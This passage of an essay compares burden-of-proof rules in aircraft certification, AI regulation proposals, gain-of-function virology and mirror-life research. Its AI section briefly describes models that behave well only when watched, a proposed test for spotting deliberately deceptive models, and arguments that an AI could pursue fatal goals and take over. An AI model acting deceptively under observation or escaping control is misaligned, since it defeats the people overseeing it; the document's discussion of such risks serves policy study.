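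Nobody can fly a billion hours before certification, so the manufacturer has to calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. Suppose two locks hold the reverser shut, and each fails with probability *p* = 1 in 100,000 per hour. If the failures are independent, both locks fail in the same hour with probability *p*², or one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target. But suppose a hydraulic leak, with probability *c* = 1 in a million per hour, could release both locks. The total is roughly *p*² + *c*, or about one in a million, which is a thousand times worse than the target. The manufacturer therefore has to look for common causes, for example by studying each part of the aircraft for anything that could damage both locks at once.

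One lock could also break without anyone noticing, because the other still holds. Engineers call this a latent failure. The aircraft might fly for months with only one working lock. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer that can't eliminate such a failure should generally keep the chance that it is present at or below one in 1,000. The other lock must then fail no more than about once in a million hours, so that the combined chance is again one in a billion.

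The calculation is weaker when it depends on people. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error. If a warning is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the crew, the manufacturer may assume that the pilots will respond correctly. It should check this assumption with pilots and human factors specialists, and in complicated cases with simulators or flight tests.

Under FAA guidance, a manufacturer that can't validate an important assumption should build extra caution into the design or the analysis, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, even a calculated probability of less than one in a billion is not enough to show compliance.

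### Software that nobody can test completely

Engineers can measure how quickly locks wear out, but software doesn't wear out. A mistake in a program has the same effect whenever the same circumstances arise, and a complex program has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore instead accepts development assurance, which requires developers to write and check code more rigorously when an error would have worse effects.

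The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in December 2011. It assigns software to Level A if an error could contribute to a catastrophic failure, and to Levels B to E for the four less serious classes of failure. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 63 at C, 26 at D and none at E. At Level D, tests must cover the program's high-level requirements, and at Level C they must also run every statement in the code.

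The tests at Level A go further. Suppose the program opens the reverser only if the aircraft is on the ground, the pilot has pulled the lever and the engine is idling. The developer must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough. All three conditions hold in the first test, and only one fails in each of the others, a different one each time.

Holloway, a NASA engineer, tried to reconstruct the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. He found that it equates correct software with safe software, assuming that the requirements given to the programmers are valid. That assumption can fail, as it did in September 1993 when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with an unexpected tailwind. The software did what its designers had specified, and it didn't detect the landing at first because the weight had not settled on both main wheels. The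 reversers and the wing panels that help an aircraft brake came into action about nine seconds late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

### Doubts about a new design

If an FAA specialist doubts that the usual evidence is enough for the new reverser, the agency can raise an **issue paper**. The paper describes the problem and the FAA's position, and the manufacturer adds its own position. The objection stays open until the FAA records a conclusion, and the FAA normally closes a project's issue papers before it grants the certificate. This reduces some of the "churn" that NASA's engineers described, because each disagreement has a document, an owner and an end point. But it works only if somebody who understands the problem raises the paper.

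When a design has features that the general regulations didn't anticipate, the FAA writes **special conditions**, which its *System Safety Assessments* (2024) defines as rules for a particular design with novel or unusual features. In 2007, the agency wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. Boeing calculated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within two weeks. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded the 787 for three months. The FAA had correctly identified the battery as new, but neither the agency nor Boeing knew enough to assess it.

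### The accident record, and rules written after crashes

Airlines carried about 5 billion passengers on 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, according to ICAO, the UN civil aviation agency. They had 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of these were fatal, or 0.11 per million departures, and 387 people died. Flight Safety Foundation reports that 260 of them died in the June crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which investigators are still examining.

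If the average flight lasts about two hours, airlines had one fatal accident for every 19 million flight hours. The regulators who prepared for Concorde had assumed about one severe accident per million hours. The rate varies considerably from year to year, and the ten fatal accidents in 2024 imply about one per 7 million hours. Certification also isn't the only reason for the low rate, because pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance improved over the same decades. Still, airlines would be very unlikely to have this record if the certification system had seriously misjudged how often aircraft fail.

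Critics reply that regulators wrote many of the rules only after people had died. In May 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, killing all 223 people on board. Boeing had shown in low-speed tests that pilots could control the aircraft with a reverser open, and regulators had accepted this as evidence that they could also do so at higher speeds. After the crash, the FAA ordered an additional lock on the reversers.

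The FAA's most recent major rule on system safety supports the critics. The FAA adopted it in August 2024, saying that accidents, incidents and other problems in service had made it necessary. Until then, FAA regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a disaster. The FAA was also responding to recommendations that US accident investigators made in 1999, after a 1994 crash in which the rudder of a USAir Boeing 737 apparently swung the wrong way and 132 people died. The FAA had ordered changes to existing 737s well before 2024, but it did not write the broader lesson into the rules for new designs until 30 years after the crash.

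Defenders reply that once regulators learn a lesson, every later design has to reflect it. If the FAA changes a certification rule, every manufacturer that applies for a new type certificate has to follow it, and the agency can also order changes to aircraft already in service. The same kind of crash therefore shouldn't happen again in another company's aircraft. By contrast, after CrowdStrike learned to release its data files in stages, other security companies remained free to ignore the lesson.

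That is a strong reply, but accepting it means accepting part of Wildavsky's case. Aviation engineers analyse the hazards they can foresee and learn about the rest from failures. They can take this approach because even a terrible crash kills hundreds of people, not millions, and usually leaves evidence of what went wrong. New rules also apply less widely than the reply suggests. A company that modifies an existing aircraft can sometimes keep to older rules, and the 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

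### How MCAS changed during development

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its new engines were larger and sat further forward, so in some steep manoeuvres the nose tended to rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

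In the original design, MCAS operated only in sharp turns at high speed. It acted only when measurements showed both a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a strong acceleration. It could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed. Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to those conditions and removed the acceleration requirement, because there is no strong acceleration in them. The stabiliser also has less effect at low speed, so they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half its full travel in that direction. MCAS could now act on a reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, and if the pilots corrected the movement, it could act again five seconds later.

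Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in extreme manoeuvres. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so neither classification prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor. Both depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise and counter the problem within a few seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. If Boeing had adopted that classification, it would have had to redesign MCAS.

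A Boeing engineer raised the right objection in December 2015, asking in an email whether the design was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation." Boeing kept the single sensor on the grounds that pilots would respond in time, which was the assumption that needed testing.

### Boeing as its own reviewer

The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide whether much of the design meets regulations. These employees represent the FAA, but the manufacturer pays them. The FAA delegated most of the certification work on the MAX to such employees at Boeing, eventually including the approval of MCAS. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

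Delegation also made it harder for anyone at the FAA to see the whole of MCAS. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew about the 2016 changes, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep that training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator sessions. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

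In 2019, an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification. It concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. The panel thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' other controls. Without an issue paper, the FAA had no open objection to resolve, and it certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017.

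### The default after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had to show that the MAX was safe to get it certified, but once it was certified, anyone who wanted to ground it had to show that it was unsafe. The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 that told pilots how to respond to the fault, but the directive didn't name MCAS. The MAX stayed in service while Boeing worked on a software fix.

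In early December, the FAA estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency assumed that the fleet would eventually reach about 4,800 aircraft and that one crew in a hundred would fail to respond properly. If each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a fault that just met the one-in-a-billion target would cause, on average, less than half a crash across the fleet.

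The decision to let the MAX fly is easier to understand when the risk is calculated over a shorter period. Under the same assumptions, the fleet of roughly 350 aircraft then in service had about a 2 percent chance of another such crash in the following seven months. FAA officials judged that the directive would reduce the danger enough in the meantime. But even 2 percent is a lot when a crash can kill more than 150 people, and the estimate was almost certainly too low, because the fleet had already had one crash in well under a million flight hours and the calculation still assumed that nearly every crew would respond correctly.

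On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, and the European Union followed on March 12. That same day, the acting head of the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and provided "no basis to order grounding". The FAA grounded the aircraft on March 13, after satellite data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two crashes. All these regulators had incomplete evidence, but the FAA let flights continue while it waited for more.

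The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted that both Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the regulations, and concluded that the regulatory system itself needed repair. A defender of objection-first engineering could say that Boeing and the FAA had abandoned objection-first principles by leaving a critical assumption untested and letting an interested party review it. Both readings have some merit. The standard for catastrophic failures would have ruled out the single sensor, but people had to decide whether it applied, and Boeing, which would have paid for a stricter answer, had a large part in that decision.

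### Reforms since the crashes

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't overpower the pilots' controls. Pilots must train for it in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gives the FAA more control over company employees who act on its behalf, and allows penalties for managers who interfere with them. The Act also calls for applicants to clearly document certain technical details, failure modes and the time pilots will need to respond, an instruction the FAA carried out in its 2024 guidance. This addresses the assumption that failed on the MAX, although the guidance still lets manufacturers count a correct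 crew response as a safeguard.

Other reforms have been weaker. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after a set deadline unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, so in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements. The FAA also still delegates certification work to manufacturers. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put its bolts back. This manufacturing failure showed that an approved design protects passengers only if the company builds the aircraft properly.

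### Asking AI developers for evidence of acceptable risk

Some researchers want AI developers to bear the same burden of proof as aircraft manufacturers. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes that anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk AI system should have to show a regulator that its risks are below set limits. Tests that found no dangers would not be enough, and a developer whose evidence was inconclusive could not go ahead.

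The regulator would choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock. These would need a good deal of work. Aircraft limits apply per hour of flight, but the paper doesn't specify whether its limits apply per model, per year or per company. The figures also look less strict given the stakes. If a loss of control killed all 8 billion people alive, a probability of 1 in 100,000 would still mean an average of 80,000 deaths.

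The developer could support its case with evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings and training. It would also describe its security, safety culture and emergency plans. One proposed test deals with the possibility that a model behaves well only because it thinks somebody is watching. Testers would prepare perhaps 100 models, some of them trained to deceive, and show the developer only cases in which honest and deceptive models give identical answers. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models from their internal workings alone. If it could do so in many different settings, its finding that its own model was not deceptive would be much more credible.

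Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that much of this evidence didn't yet exist. When they wrote, research on the internal workings of models had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and frontier systems had few formal guarantees. A strict regulator might therefore have had to refuse every application for the most capable models. Critics see this as effectively a ban. Supporters can reply that an aircraft manufacturer doesn't receive a certificate either if it can't show that its reverser will stay shut, and that a refusal gives developers a strong reason to fund the missing research.

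### Asking for scientific consensus before building

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first signatories, along with Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. In a US poll that the institute published at the same time, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was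 safe and controllable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description resembles affirmative safety, but the two conditions could lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company has excellent evidence that its system is safe, and a competent regulator accepts it, but 40 percent of the relevant scientists remain unconvinced. The company may proceed under affirmative safety but not under the statement, because there is no broad consensus. Scientists could also reach a consensus based on weak evidence, and a regulator with a fixed limit might still refuse permission.

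A company that must show acceptable risk can ask the regulator what evidence is missing and try to produce it, but the statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how much disagreement it could include. Aviation has never required such a consensus. The FAA decides whether to certify a design after the manufacturer has built and flown it. The signatories have a reason to want an earlier decision, since a prototype aircraft endangers its crew and perhaps some people on the ground, while a superintelligent prototype might endanger everyone. But AI models improve in steps, so someone would still have to determine when a company had moved from building an ordinary frontier model to building a superintelligence.

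In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, go further and argue that developers don't design a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read from those numbers what the system will pursue once it becomes much more capable. They expect it to pursue strange aims that people would not survive. They also argue that engineers would have to succeed on the first attempt. A safety method that works on every system too weak to take over may still fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and nobody could try again after that.

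They therefore want governments to agree to halt this work worldwide. Their proposals include monitoring any sizeable collection of advanced AI chips, with a threshold as low as eight of the best chips of 2024, and banning research that would make powerful AI cheaper to build. They accept that governments should use force to uphold the agreement if necessary. Their proposals include no equivalent of a type certificate that a company could apply for, because Yudkowsky and Soares think no existing method could produce a system that deserved one.

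Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on the burden of proof than advocates of affirmative safety do, because they claim to know roughly how the attempt would end. Their critics dispute this claim, especially the step from "nobody can choose an AI's goals precisely" to "its goals will be fatal to us". A system with somewhat mistaken goals could still remain under human control, or care enough about people to leave them alive. Someone who thinks the argument is merely plausible could still favour a halt, but would be relying on the burden of proof and the size of the possible loss, and would have to explain what evidence could end the halt.

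## Gain-of-function research: a field divided over which rule to follow

Scientists who study dangerous viruses have never agreed on which culture's rule to follow. Since 2011 they have argued over a small set of experiments that could make a virus more dangerous than anything in nature. The United States, which pays for much of this research, has let the work proceed, paused it, funded it after special review, suspended it and finally banned it, without settling how large the risk is.

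CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* defines gain-of-function research as altering infectious agents or toxins to increase their ability to cause disease, spread or infect new hosts. The aims of this research include predicting how viruses will evolve and designing vaccines. Much of it endangers nobody. For example, virologists have long adapted viruses to grow in animals or eggs, which often makes them weaker in people. Several common vaccines were developed this way.

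The dispute concerns a much narrower class of experiments, those that researchers can expect to produce a new **potential pandemic pathogen**. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, define this as a microbe that is likely to be virulent in people and to spread efficiently among them. They call such work a tiny portion of infectious disease research. But an accident could release a virus that can't be recalled and could kill people on every continent.

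### Asilomar, where a pause led to rules

Biologists first faced this kind of choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until the hazards had been evaluated, including some that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Berg and his colleagues had no evidence that the experiments would hurt anyone. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied.

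About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated hazard. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would continue to defer the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Researchers now had to satisfy a biosafety committee at their own institution that their precautions were adequate. NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as experience accumulated, but did not propose replacing them altogether until its *Request for Comment* (2026).

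Asilomar is the usual example of scientists handling a hazard well, and the participants kept the pause short and got useful work going again. But recombinant DNA research turned out to be much safer than they had feared, so their precautions never had to contain a very dangerous organism. The participants were also judging their own field, and they left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

### The bird flu experiments

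H5N1 bird flu has killed around 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 contagious between mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion through a different experiment. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, both groups were looking for genetic markers that health officials could watch for in wild viruses.

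The US government funded the work after ordinary reviews of scientific merit and laboratory safety, and nobody required the scientists to show that the results were worth the risk of a pandemic. The main objection came after the scientists had made the viruses. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against publishing the papers because the details might help somebody make a weapon. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both papers that year.

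In January 2012, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, but it lasted until January 2013. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they then returned to work and the government published new rules a few weeks later. Anyone seeking federal money for this kind of H5N1 experiment now had to persuade the Department of Health and Human Services beforehand that the question mattered to public health, that no safer method could answer it, and that the laboratory could manage the risks.

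Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute was a key funder of flu research, thought the benefits outweighed the risks. But Medical News Today reported in 2012 that he also thought scientists had not yet done enough to involve the public and make the case for proceeding. He thus accepted that the research's proponents had the burden of proof and had not yet met it.

### Two camps and a funding pause

The argument intensified in 2014, partly because of accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs some of the best laboratories in the country. Staff there sent anthrax bacteria they believed were dead out of a secure laboratory, and shipped a flu sample without knowing it contained H5N1.

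In July, a group of scientists including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, formed the Cambridge Working Group. Their statement, quoted in ZNetwork's *An accident waiting to happen*, said that accidental infection with any pathogen is concerning, but that newly created potential pandemic pathogens "raise grave new concerns". They wanted to curtail experiments that create such pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits quantitatively, objectively and credibly, and had compared the experiments with safer approaches. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) gives the ethical argument behind this position. Lipsitch and Galvani cite the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They interpret it as allowing scientists to put human life at risk only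 if the humanitarian benefits sufficiently offset the danger and safer means can't achieve them.

Scientists for Science, a rival group that Fouchier joined, replied within weeks. Its members were confident that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and considered the research essential to understanding, preventing and treating disease. They pointed out that laboratories were already extensively regulated. They also argued that scientific benefits often come late and in unexpected ways, so calculations made beforehand tend to leave them out. If so, a rule requiring proof of benefit before an experiment would exclude much of the research that later proved valuable. Wildavsky made a similar complaint about trial without error.

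Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that money and time not spent on potential pandemic pathogens would go to other flu research, which might also have unexpected benefits. The possibility of surprise is therefore a reason to do science in general, and doesn't favour the dangerous experiments. Funders should compare what the dangerous work would add to a whole programme of vaccines, surveillance and basic research with what the same sum would add if spent on the rest of the programme. This seems right to me, though it leaves open how a funder would compare two benefits that nobody can foresee.

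In October 2014, the White House announced a pause on new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. NIH identified some 18 projects that might qualify. Surveillance and vaccine development continued, and the government could only ask privately funded laboratories and scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. During the pause, the advisory board and the National Academy of Sciences were to work out how to assess such experiments. Until then, no individual scientist's argument was supposed to be enough to win new funding. Imperiale and Casadevall objected in *Vagueness and Costs of the Pause on Gain-of-Function (GOF) Experiments on Pathogens* that the pause's boundary was unclear and that stopping research has its own costs.

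### Two estimates of the same risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby tried to supply the missing calculation. US laboratories working with the most closely regulated pathogens had reported four staff infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. This gives each laboratory at least a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per year. Models of a flu outbreak put the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives each laboratory a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a pandemic per year.

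To estimate the deaths, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would infect 24 to 38 percent of the world's 7 billion people, as past flu pandemics had, and might kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected. In figures corrected after publication, a pandemic would kill between about 20 million and 1.6 billion people, so each laboratory-year of such work would cause between 2,000 and 1.6 million deaths on average. They called the calculation illustrative and listed reasons it might be too high, including better containment in the laboratories concerned and the possibility that a virus adapted to animals would spread poorly in people.

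In January 2015, Fouchier used the same accident reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* but reached a very different result for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the chance of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker each year. He divided this by ten because his staff had long training and used airtight cabinets and protective equipment. He then reduced it by 65 percent for vaccination and by a further 80 percent for prompt treatment with antiviral drugs. With ten people in the laboratory, he expected less than one infection in a million years.

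He similarly reduced his estimate of the chance of spread. He assumed that vaccinated and treated workers would shed perhaps a hundredth as much virus and that quarantine would cut their contacts a hundredfold, then halved the result because the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once every 33 billion years.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
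|---|---|---|
| A worker becomes infected, per laboratory-year | At least 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in 1 million |
| The infection spreads | 5 to 60 percent | 0.00025 to 0.003 percent |
| Both happen, per laboratory-year | About 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |

The two results differ by a factor of about 40 million, which is the product of a roughly 2,000-fold difference in the chance of infection and a 20,000-fold difference in the chance of spread. Even if an escaped virus killed 1.6 billion people, Fouchier's figure would imply an average of about one death for every 20 years of work.

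*Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, by Lipsitch and Inglesby, disputes Fouchier's inputs one by one. If nobody has observed an event in *n* laboratory-years, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, not 1/*n*, and *n* should include only laboratories of the relevant kind. Fouchier counted bacteriology laboratories in his denominator but left their infections out of his numerator. He had little data to support his factors of 10 and 100. From clinical studies, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that vaccination and treatment together would make a worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many of the workers in the original accident data had already been vaccinated or treated, so Fouchier partly counted the same protection twice.

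Fouchier's safeguards can also fail together, like the two reverser locks that one hydraulic leak could release. Treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. In Fouchier's calculation, treatment, reduced shedding and quarantine together cut the risk 50,000-fold. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, they would cut it only ten- or twentyfold. This worry seems realistic given the CDC accidents, in which staff carried the material out of containment thinking it was harmless, and the safeguards in the first laboratory couldn't protect people in the second.

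Fouchier's point about ferrets also weakens the case for the research. If a virus that spreads between ferrets probably won't spread between people, the experiment is safer, but its results are also less useful for identifying which wild viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that a quarter of such viruses would be dangerous in humans. The risk would then fall only to a quarter of their estimate, while health officials who relied on the results would focus on the wrong virus at least three times out of four.

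Fouchier's one piece of direct evidence was that a decade of transmission studies on many flu viruses had produced no recorded staff infections, but this can't settle the dispute. Klotz (2015) calculated what different infection rates would mean for 30 laboratories, twice the number that NIH was funding for such work. At the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used, the chance of at least one infection in ten years is 45 percent, so a decade without infections is more likely than not even if their rate is correct. At Fouchier's rate the chance is 0.03 percent, but Klotz still calculated an average of 4,200 deaths when he combined that rate with less optimistic assumptions about spread.

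Fouchier's estimate is the weaker of the two, because it relies on several large reductions in risk that nobody had measured and treats them as independent. Lipsitch and Inglesby also warned that when an estimate is that low, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the estimated risk. Their own range is also open to doubt, because it spans a factor of several hundred in expected deaths and applies an average accident rate to laboratories that may be much safer than average.

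Suppose the *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule sets the limit at one in a million. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 100 times that limit, while Fouchier's highest is less than 1/30,000 of it, so the rule is of very little help to a funder who can't tell which estimate is right. The outcome then depends on the funder's default. The experiments go ahead if the funder pays for good science unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous, but they stop if the scientist has to show that they are safe enough. The US government changed its default in October 2014, although neither side had proved its case.

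### The pause ends

Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, completed a risk and benefit study commissioned by the government in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 percent. If about 15 laboratories were doing the work, that is very roughly 15 to 75 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply, but more than 40,000 times higher than Fouchier's. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.

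A government can't decide what to do from a range of 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 alone. In December 2017 the United States resumed funding and replaced the pause with a review. Harvard Chan School (2018) reports that supporters thought the research was necessary for fighting fast-changing viruses, while Lipsitch thought the decision could lead to an accidental pandemic.

The new review was called the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. If staff at a funding agency such as NIH thought a project could reasonably be expected to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, they sent it to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services. On paper, the applicant then had to meet a demanding standard by showing that the benefits justified the risks, that no equally effective and safer method existed, and that the work was ethically justifiable.

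But the committee reviewed only projects that the agency referred to it, and in its first five years it reviewed three or four, depending on the account. Defenders of the framework could say that very few scientists proposed such work. Critics thought that the agencies were defining the class too narrowly. NIH had decided, for instance, that experiments on bat coronaviruses that it helped fund in Wuhan, China, didn't need the review, because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. Similarly, the strictest certification rule hadn't been applied to Boeing's MCAS software because of how the software was classified.

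COVID-19, whose origin scientists and governments still dispute, revived the question. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that a new policy in May 2024 would send more studies to special review, although it was narrower than a 2023 proposal that had worried many scientists. Researchers and their institutions, rather than the funder, would have to identify risky projects, and they would have to do so across a wider set of pathogens. Projects in the most dangerous category would still need approval at a higher level of government. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work.

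### From review to prohibition

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but the Harvard Chan School reports that several experts thought its wording was so vague and broad that it could stop low-risk studies with large benefits.

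That seems to have happened. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the US government suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, prohibits federal funding for research that could significantly harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening immunity to it, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Earlier policies generally relied on lists of pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent.

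Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must now state in writing whether the project falls, or might fall, into the prohibited class. An official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law, and the funding agency checks it. A project that might fall into the class goes to a single independent review body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no such risk. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a prohibited result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

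Under P3CO, an applicant could concede that an experiment would create a dangerous virus and still argue that it was worth doing. The 2026 policy removes most of that option, and the applicant has to show that the experiment isn't in the banned class. However, a footnote to the definition says that some research will help develop medical countermeasures, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Reviewers may therefore still weigh benefits against harms when they decide what the ban covers, even though the ban was supposed to end that practice.

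This helps explain why people who wanted stricter rules are uneasy. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology argues that the ban will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead.

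The ban also has large gaps. It applies only to federally funded work, and the government says it needs further legislation to stop the same research everywhere else. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, although a White House group will monitor what AI makes possible there. The policy also isn't fully in force. Agencies' 120-day deadline for issuing detailed guidance passed in mid-November, but Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes updated that month, still described the flagged NIH projects as on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Some scientists have now waited well over a year for a decision on whether their work is dangerous.

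### Mirror life, where the objection came first

Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 specialists thought it was at least a decade away.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. They worried that immune systems, which recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might also be unable to attack mirror bacteria. If the bacteria could find enough food, they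 might spread through people, animals and plants, and nobody would be able to remove them. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not pose extraordinary dangers, and that funders should not support attempts.

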